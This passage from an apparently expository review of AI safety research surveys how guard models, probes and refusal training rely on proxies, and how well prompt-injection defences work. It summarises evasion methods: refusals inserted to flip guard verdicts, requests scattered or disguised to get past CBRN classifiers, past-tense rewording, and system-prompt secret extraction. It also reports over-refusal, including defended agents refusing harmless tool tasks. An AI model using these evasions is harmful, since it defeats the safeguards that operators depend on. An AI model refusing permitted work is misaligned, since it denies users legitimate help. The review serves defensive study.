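To test this, they took 282 answers labelled harmful and inserted a short refusal at the beginning of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals on each answer and counted a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

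| Guard model | Training data | Harmful answers caught, unaltered | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

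The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful answers, so the 37.7% figure understates the effect on WildGuard, which caught only about 190 of them to begin with. The refusals flipped about 106 of those correct verdicts, more than half, and reduced WildGuard's detection rate from 67% to about 30%.

The effect grew as the added words came closer to a full refusal. A fragment that reused words from the refusal but refused nothing flipped no verdicts, an incomplete refusal flipped 4.6%, a complete one flipped 21.4%, and a complete one with an apology flipped 37.7%. Individual alarming or reassuring words would not produce this pattern. Refusals at the end of the answer also worked, flipping 59.4% of WildGuard's verdicts on a second test set. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is not public, were less affected, but a refusal at the start of the answer still flipped 6% to 18% of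 their verdicts.

WildGuard also labels whether an answer is a refusal. In about 38% of the cases where a refusal changed the harm label from "harmful" to "unharmful", the refusal label stayed the same. Misclassifying the whole answer as a refusal therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

The two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe answers that explain a danger, offer an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere. These answers may explain the low sensitivity, but the guards differ in other ways too, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain WildGuard on more varied answers. It is also unclear why extra safe answers would help, since they don't supply the missing combination, a harmful answer with a refusal in it. Perhaps, when many safe answers contain no refusal, a guard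 has to learn something about their content to recognise them.

Feng and colleagues also repaired existing guards without retraining them. They searched for a small set of internal components that reproduced the mistaken verdicts and could be removed without losing the correct ones, then permanently disabled it. This removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the components they considered. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards that report refusals recognised 96.9% of real ones, down from 98.9%. The search used only refusals at the start of an answer, but failures from refusals at the end also fell, from 12.2% to 2.8%. However, the search and these tests used the same three refusals, and an attacker could write a different one.

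### Better transfer without a claim about harm

Despite these failures, probes can be made to work better on new data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this by adding a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the answer the user receives.

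David and Fomin tested this on 13 benchmarks, again leaving one out at a time. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose probe had little room to improve. It rose in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset that contained harmful prompts. On Gemma, some of the benefit came from adding any text at all, since an irrelevant sentence raised the average by 1.3 points, but such a sentence had no effect on Llama.

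The instruction worked about as well when it asked the model to choose between two unexplained classes, "A" and "B". That version raised the AUC by 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. The request to classify seems to matter more for the ranking than the words "malicious" and "benign", although naming the real classes helped at a very low false-positive rate.

David and Fomin take the result with "A" and "B" as an answer to the worry about trigger words, because that instruction contains no vocabulary associated with attacks. The result shows that the gain doesn't depend on such words in the instruction. But every prompt gets the same instruction, so its wording could not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the probe may still react to alarming words in the prompt itself. David and Fomin show that the probe's scores transfer better, and say they do not claim that it detects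 harmfulness. Better transfer is useful to a developer even if the probe tracks only a proxy, because that proxy accompanies harm in more datasets.

### Production classifiers under repeated attack

A company can also strengthen a classifier by paying people to break it and then fixing the weaknesses they find. Cunningham and colleagues describe several rounds of this at Anthropic. Testers tried to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

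The earliest system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic responded with a classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together, and later added a first stage that uses less compute.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
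|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last row rests on a single vulnerability, which testers found in about 1,736 hours of work. At the earliest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be nearly one in two. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, and the questions and rewards also changed between rounds. There is firmer evidence of progress in how much detail the attacks obtained. Four attacks got the earliest system to answer every question in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, while none did so against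 the production system. Outside experts did manage this against the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Such testing corrects many of the faults that Wang and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues also tried probes on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not used in training, and only about 1.4% of the attacks got past the best probe. This resembles leaving out a dataset, except that the held-out source is a group of people, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the habits of the attackers it was trained on.

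The probe could still succeed by recognising the subject. All the attacks concerned the same few kinds of weapon, so a probe that reacted to dangerous chemistry or biology in a suspicious setting would also stop most of them. The low refusal rate on ordinary traffic, 0.05%, is weak evidence against this, because few users ask expert questions about pathogens or toxic compounds. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, as expected if it relied partly on the subject. Their main experiments do not compare harmful and harmless questions with the same technical vocabulary. The evidence therefore suggests that the classifiers catch a wider range of attacks, but it can't establish that they respond to harm.

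Combining classifiers may extend that coverage. The probe and the guard model erred more independently than two guard models did, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. If they rely partly on different proxies, an attacker has to avoid both proxies at once.

OpenAI openly uses a proxy for part of the same job. According to a description that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the first stage of one of its systems only checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines those that do. Biology students will often trigger the first stage, but this does little harm because that stage doesn't refuse anything. The more serious error would be failing to classify a dangerous conversation as biology, because that conversation would never reach the second stage.

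## When the text does not contain the property: defences against prompt injection

A request for help making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever types it, so a harmfulness classifier can find the relevant property in the text. Whether an instruction is a prompt injection depends instead on its provenance (where the text came from) and authority (what its source is entitled to ask for). For example, "Forward the March invoices to this address" is a legitimate instruction when it comes from the user, but an attack when it comes from a web page that the user's agent reads.

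Suppose an agent reads the same sentence 1,000 times, 950 times from users and 50 times from hostile pages. A detector given only the sentence has to return the same result every time, so it either misses all 50 attacks or blocks all 950 legitimate requests. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the sentence does not show where it came from.

### An argument that training can teach only wording

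Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, build this observation into a general case against training models to resist injection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Text is harmful because of what it says, so a model can learn to recognise harmful text from labelled examples.
2. An action is harmful because of its relation to something else. Either it uses more authority than the user granted, or it carries out an instruction from someone with no authority.
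3. Neither the user's grant nor the instruction's provenance appears in the text that the model reads.
4. Training on labelled text can therefore teach a model only the features of wording that accompanied attacks in the examples.
5. So training cannot make an agent's actions safe. Software outside the model, which knows what the user granted, has to check them.

They also write the second premise in symbols. If auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted, the action stays within bounds when auth(a) ⊆ A. An agent asked to tidy one folder might use a tool restricted to that folder or one that can change the whole account. Both tools can do this, so a score that records only whether the agent refused or complied can't distinguish between them. This part of the argument seems right.

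The first premise is slightly oversimplified, since a password in an answer is harmless if the answer goes to the password's owner. The third premise matters more, and it is too strong as stated. An agent's input usually includes the user's request and markers that show which passages came from a tool. If a model receives the request "summarise this page", followed by a marked page that contains a request for the user's invoices, it can reasonably conclude that the user never asked for the invoices to be sent. Step 4 holds for a detector that receives an isolated passage, but not for a model that receives the whole exchange. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that systems which screen incoming material often lack the necessary context.

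### How far models use the markers

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from markers where text came from. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give a developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, priority over the user's message. Each system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests. They then made matched pairs by adding a sentence that cancelled this rule either to the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or to the system prompt, where the model should follow it.

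The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with the sentence in the user's message and 99.2% with it in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% of the time with it in the user's message and 74% with it in the system prompt. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to who was speaking, and a test with the sentence only in user messages would have missed this. The experiment used only 50 samples.

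In further experiments on Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the model used two proxies for the source of a text. It followed familiar kinds of task, such as grammar checks, whichever role they came from, and it gave special weight to text near the start of the prompt. Adding training examples with the two roles' contents swapped raised its resistance to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%. Changing the tokens' position numbers to put a wide gap between the system prompt and the user's message also helped. Training can therefore bring a model closer to following source, but the researchers warn that after one shortcut is patched, people tend to discover another.

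Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same weakness in models' activations. In ordinary conversations, text marked as the user's also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on those conversations could learn either the marker or the style. To avoid this, they wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained probes to identify the marker from the activations. They then took 200 real conversations and marked the users' messages as tool output. Across four open models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text was a user's, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

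This suggests that style outweighs markers inside these models. Style is the less trustworthy sign, because an attacker can imitate a user's style but normally cannot change the markers. The probes show what a simple classifier can read from the activations, which isn't necessarily what the model acts on.

### Two defences with different shortcuts

In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao tested what models learn from two well-known defences. StruQ fine-tunes a model on prompts in which markers separate instructions from outside material. SecAlign fine-tunes it on pairs of answers, one that obeys an injection and one that doesn't, to make it prefer the second. Li and Zhao measured false positives with 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half the passages were about security and the rest were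 about other technical topics. The table gives the share of passages that each defended model refused.

| Defended model | General passages | Security passages |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ on Llama-3 | 70.0% (21 of 30) | 71.0% (22 of 31) |
| SecAlign on Llama-3 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 45.2% (14 of 31) |
| SecAlign on Mistral | 6.7% (2 of 30) | 64.5% (20 of 31) |

The undefended models refused none of them. StruQ seems to have taught Llama-3 to react to the trigger words anywhere, while SecAlign taught both models to react mainly when the subject was security. The two defences have the same stated target but apparently follow different proxies. The table cannot show whether SecAlign's models needed the trigger words, because it has no security passages without them.

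Li and Zhao chose these samples from a larger test because they exposed such failures, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary documents. The selection also undermines their most striking result, that defended versions of Llama-3 refused only 27% and 37% of attacks while the undefended model refused 83%. They included 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, so the set was bound to show a large drop in refusals.

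*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), a companion study by Li, Yu and colleagues, comes closer to a counterfactual test by running five injection detectors on harmless prompts with and without their trigger words. Removing the words cut one detector's false-positive rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, but another's only from 87.6% to 86.7%, so the second detector was evidently reacting to something else.

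Li and colleagues also put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Position can serve as a proxy for an instruction's source because injected instructions usually arrive in tool output, after the user's request, but the proxy fails when a user asks for two things in one message.

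### The cost on harmless tasks

Li and Zhao then gave the models 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging work. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results.

| Model and defence | Valid first step | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
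| Mistral, none | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step, an agent has not yet read any outside material, so a suspicious phrase in that material cannot have caused failures there. The StruQ models mostly produced malformed commands, and the SecAlign models refused to use the tools they had. The software let the model try again after a failure. This apparently rescued most tasks for Llama-3 with StruQ, but Mistral with SecAlign used up its ten steps on 96 of the 97 tasks. For every model, the shares of tasks finished and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so "finished" probably includes tasks that the agent completed incorrectly.

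Some of the damage may come from how these versions were trained. In Li and Zhao's example of their SecAlign data, the preferred answer declines the user's harmless request because the file contains an injection, although a better answer would do what the user asked and ignore the injection. A model that learns from many such refusals could easily become reluctant to use tools. Meta's own version, Meta SecAlign, took a valid first step on 94.8% of the tasks and finished 85.6% of them, so this kind of training does not always cause heavy losses.

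Meta SecAlign also has a separate role for untrusted material. When the researchers put all tool results in that role, it finished 89.7% of the tasks without a single refusal or warning. They count the missing warnings against it, but a defence should let the model finish a harmless task despite a few stray phrases. Software can mark a fetched web page as untrusted because of its source, without judging what it says, which answers their objection that the role is circular because a developer must identify hostile content before marking it. The objection does hold when users paste hostile text into their own messages. Even correct markers don't guarantee protection, since adaptive attacks defeat Meta SecAlign much more often than fixed ones do.

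### Checking permissions and the origin of data

Software around the model can check authority more directly. Progent, for example, compares every tool call with rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

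With Progent, attack success on messaging tasks fell from 58.3% to 10.8%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 47.5% to 20.8%, so attacks may have failed partly because the agent did less overall. On banking tasks, attack success fell from 19.0% to 1.9% while task completion stayed at 31.9%, which is much better evidence that the rules stopped the right actions. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack, and they suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also relies on a language model to write and update its rules, so part of the check still depends on reading text.

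Other systems track provenance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and carries the labels along as the agent works. A rule might then forbid the agent from using an untrusted value as the recipient of a payment, even if the value looks harmless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) explains that some designs also split the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while the other reads that data but can only return values. CaMeL, which refines this design, solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded.

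The labels are hard to maintain once a model has rewritten the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that ordinary tracking follows values through memory, but an agent may paraphrase a hostile page or let it influence a later choice without copying a word. Software could treat everything the model writes after reading the page as untrusted, but this would block a lot of useful work. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar, untrusted text has to influence an action. Systems such as CaMeL ask the user to approve such steps, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

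Provenance is also only a proxy for authority. A user who says "follow the installation guide on this page" gives the page some authority, so a rule to ignore all instructions from web pages would be wrong in this case. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that included helpful instructions from the environment, and almost all the defences that had scored near-perfectly on older benchmarks struggled. But this proxy is stated openly, unlike the trigger words that models learned through StruQ, so developers can predict where it will fail.

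None of these checks stops an injection meant only to produce a misleading summary, because the agent takes no forbidden action. They also don't catch every leak. OpenAI describes a further safeguard in ChatGPT that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, then blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

### Checking answers for known secrets

The simplest direct check is an output filter, which searches outgoing text for information that must not be disclosed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other defences. Several of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second language model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten prompts per round and learned from earlier replies.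 Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker took the role of the user, so the question of authority was what a user may see. The table shows seven of the nine configurations tested, leaving out the one with no defence and the one that combined every defence except the output filter.

| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening prompts for attacks | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
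| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences combined | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks a reply if it contains text from the system prompt. In repeated runs, Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the figure may apply to each configuration.)

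This result is weaker than it looks because the scoring program, like the filter, detected leaks by searching replies for exact text from the system prompt. The filter had already blocked almost anything the program could have counted, so the score would have been about zero whatever the attacker did. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss reworded or encoded secrets. The test therefore confirms that the filter's code works, but doesn't measure how often a secret got out in another form.

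The scores also weaken the claim that only output filtering held. Without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks on the combined defences obtained something, but the most successful scored 0.10, and obtaining a single secret would have scored 0.30. By the study's own measure, the remaining defences also protected all three secrets and leaked only fragments such as the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions.

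Still, the filter has an advantage over a detector that tries to recognise attacks. The operator knows the three secrets in advance, and whether a reply contains one of them word for word is a property of the text. The check doesn't depend on who asked or why, and no wording in the prompt can change how the filter compares strings. Few other targets can be checked this way, because nobody can list every payment that a user would not have authorised, or every private fact that an agent might find in an inbox. For credentials, Deep and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the prompt, so that the model cannot reveal them, and letting separate software use them on the model's behalf.

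## What refusal tuning teaches a model to react to

Refusal tuning changes the model itself, so there is no separate filter to inspect. Researchers have to use the model's training examples and behaviour to work out what it reacts to.

### The training objective

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the usual objective as

L = α × Σ loss(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ loss(harmless request, answer).

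The loss for one example is the sum of −log p over the tokens of the desired response, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce L. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusals count relative to answers to harmless requests. At α = 1, only the refusals count.

Harm affects the formula only through someone's decision about which requests go into which sum, so any rule that sorts the training requests correctly will reduce L. One of Xue and colleagues' examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The fakery makes it harmful, but the request also contains the words "Can you help me", a plan to make a video and a product to endorse. Training pairs all of these features with a refusal. If the harmless examples contain no videos or endorsements, the data doesn't show which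 feature called for the refusal.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how training a model to refuse one request, x, also changes its probability of refusing another, x′. The change is roughly proportional to a quantity K(x′, x), which is large when training on the two requests would push the weights in similar directions. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. K between harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming wording was high throughout training, so refusals of both rose together. By the time the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, they also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts with alarming wording. Early in training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

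To fix this, they add a stage before refusal tuning that trains the model to produce different activations for harmful prompts and lookalikes. They report that this reduces over-refusal and keeps the safety gains. However, the 250 lookalikes in this stage came from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the other four are better evidence.

### Harmful requests with the harm removed

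Xue and colleagues directly tested whether harmless wording becomes a cue for refusal. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep as much of the rest as it could. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. They call these rewritten requests refusal triggers, and made three looser rewordings of each. The table gives refusal rates for a version of Llama 3 that had lost its original refusal training, before and after they tuned it again.

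| Harmless test requests | Before tuning | Tuned on harmful data only (α = 1) | Tuned with harmless data mixed in (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| The same, paraphrased | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general idea kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the results with harmless data mixed in, every request is harmless, yet refusal fell by 26 points as the wording moved away from the training examples. We would expect this if the wording of harmful requests had become a proxy for harm. We can learn little about triggers from the rates for harmful data alone, since a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything.

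Triggers can't be the whole explanation. In the main experiment, the same model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems after tuning on data that included about 22,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Maths problems have little in common with harmful requests, so something else about this training also made the model refuse. The rates are therefore a poor guide to over-refusal in commercial models, which do answer maths questions.

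Xue and colleagues then replaced the Alpaca instructions with only 248 harmless requests built from the triggers.

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned with Alpaca | Tuned with matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
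| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model also answered a few more harmful requests. They work for the same reason that matched pairs work in a test. If a harmful request and a harmless one share nearly all their wording, the model can't use the wording to tell them apart and has to learn some other difference. The match also has to be close. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the looser rewordings instead, the model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary chat requests, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests it answered fell to about 4%. Even with close matches, it refused far more harmless requests than before tuning.

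### Stock refusals and single words

The responses in the training data matter as well as the requests. A typical refusal has a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by reasons. To separate the two, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

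| Safety responses in training | Harmless lookalikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The requests were the same in every case, so the differences come from the responses. Kim and Kim argue that training attaches the stock sentence to whatever superficial features the harmful requests share. Reasons differ from one request to the next, so producing them depends more on what the user asked. Moving the stock sentence to the end of the response also raised the share of lookalikes answered from 39% to 60%. Training on reasons alone caused a small but visible drop in safety on one of the two harmful collections.

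Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one alarming word with no role in the request to the end of prompts that eight open models had previously answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a related test on one model, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, which suggests that the model had some reason for caution and wasn't reacting to vocabulary alone.

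Their other experiment is closer to a counterfactual test. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. The models already tended to refuse these requests, so the effect on everyday prompts is probably smaller.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately in tests of small open models and found that refusal depended mainly on harm and to a lesser extent on wording. Tuned models appear to respond to both harm, the intended target, and alarming wording, its proxy, in proportions that differ between models.

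Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public collections and found that they rarely failed the classic tests of over-refusal. Models still refuse some legitimate questions on more specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology research prompts, frontier models refused 20% of the prompts written to be legitimate. Across the whole set, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for some models to 94.9% for another. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, whereas a safeguard that tracked risk would refuse borderline prompts more often. This pattern would make more sense if refusals depended partly on the subject. Some refusals may have come from a separate classifier rather than the model, which is why Jordan counted blocks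 by providers' classifiers separately.

### Two findings from 2024

Over-refusal is the more visible problem because annoyed users report it, but if refusal depends partly on wording, harmful requests without the usual wording should also get through. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models that refused nearly every harmful request in its direct form often answered when it was rewritten in the past tense. With up to 20 rewordings of each request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, rose from 1% to 88%. This failure is surprising because refusal training tends to carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain few past-tense requests, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Treating them that way is partly sensible,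 since most questions about the past are innocent.

Adding the missing examples to the training data closed this gap but made the model refuse more in general. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on various mixtures of refusals and ordinary conversations, then measured how often it refused harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the training mixture | Attack success after the change of tense | Over-refusal |
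|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The other finding is that safety training mainly changed how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training by measuring the KL divergence at each token. This is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ. On harmful answers, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

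Changing only the first few words of a model's responses is enough to pass ordinary safety tests. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the test requests. When researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such words. The safety of the whole response therefore depended on its first words, and when a response began differently, little of the effect of safety training remained. A test that only sends harmful requests and counts refusals would not reveal this.

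### Why training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues point out that people who write training examples have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Training on ratings doesn't teach this either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it gets no low ratings for continuing one.

The loss function adds to the problem. Suppose an untuned model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01. The loss for that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Once the response reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model might give "request" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of only 0.05, so later tokens like this one barely change the weights. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that if the untuned model gives every later token a probability near 1, those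 tokens contribute almost nothing to the first steps of training. In the two Llama models they measured, the later tokens were much more predictable than the first few but far from certain, so the theorem describes a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation, in which the training signal concentrates on the early tokens and decays along the response.

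### Training that reaches further into the response

Qi and colleagues proposed adding the missing examples, which begin with harmful text and then turn to a refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested how far the benefit extends by giving models responses that already contained harmful text and checking whether they stopped. With 500 tokens of such text, an ordinary version of Gemma 2 refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four test sets, while a version with this deeper training refused in 47% to 61%. The version with deeper training refused 12.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version. But the improvement shrank as the harmful text grew longer, and the researchers conclude that deeper training pushes the failure point further into the response without removing it.

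Deeper training also doesn't change which requests set off a refusal. Xue and colleagues repeated their trigger experiment on Llama 2 with a form of deeper training in which the refusal follows a brief agreeable opening. With harmless data mixed into the training, the model refused 67% of the harmless remainders, up from 22% before tuning.

The order of training examples also matters. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting with prompts that the model already answered in nearly the safe way before this training. Compared with random order, this lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar test sets by 13.6 points, with almost no over-refusal, and the effect extended beyond the first few tokens. They had to clean the data first, because 82% of the answers marked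 as preferable in one widely used collection were unsafe. Many of those labels recorded only which of two bad answers was less bad, so a model trained on them would have learned something other than to avoid harm.

A more ambitious approach trains the model to write out its reasoning about a request before it answers. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that, after this training, the difference between the trained and untrained models was spread across the written assessment, no longer concentrated in the first tokens, and peaked near where the model commits to a decision. But some of the old behaviour seems to survive. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones and took eight responses to each harmful prompt. The unsafe responses resembled the original model's output more than the safe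 ones did, and many prompts whose first response was unsafe produced safe responses more than half the time.

It is also unclear how much the written reasoning affects whether a model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models and could predict fairly well whether each would refuse before it had written any visible reasoning (AUC 0.84 to 0.95). After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and each model got better at handling either harmful prompts or harmless ones, but not both. Existing methods for encouraging deliberation mostly increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike.

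These results are compatible with those of *ShallowDefend*, because training can change the probabilities of many tokens in the reasoning even if the prompt has already largely settled the outcome. An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. But a long explanation that mentions harm is weak evidence that the explanation produced the refusal.

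### Identical training, different weaknesses

Chance has more influence on which cues make a model refuse than most developers would probably expect. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 models with a billion weights each. The models came from 25 recipes for selecting and mixing the text used in pretraining, the first round of training. Each recipe had three pretraining runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

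They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, because the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the prompts' success rates, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models had the same pattern of weak and strong points.

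| What the two models shared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models from the same run failed on almost exactly the same prompts. The correlation between two models' failures was 0.173 lower when they came from separate runs on the same data, and only another 0.032 lower when the data also differed. Correlations followed this order in all 25 recipes, and the gap between same-run pairs and pairs from separate runs on the same data was about the same when the researchers substituted other public safety data. Refusal training is underspecified, since the same procedure can produce models that refuse for somewhat different reasons.

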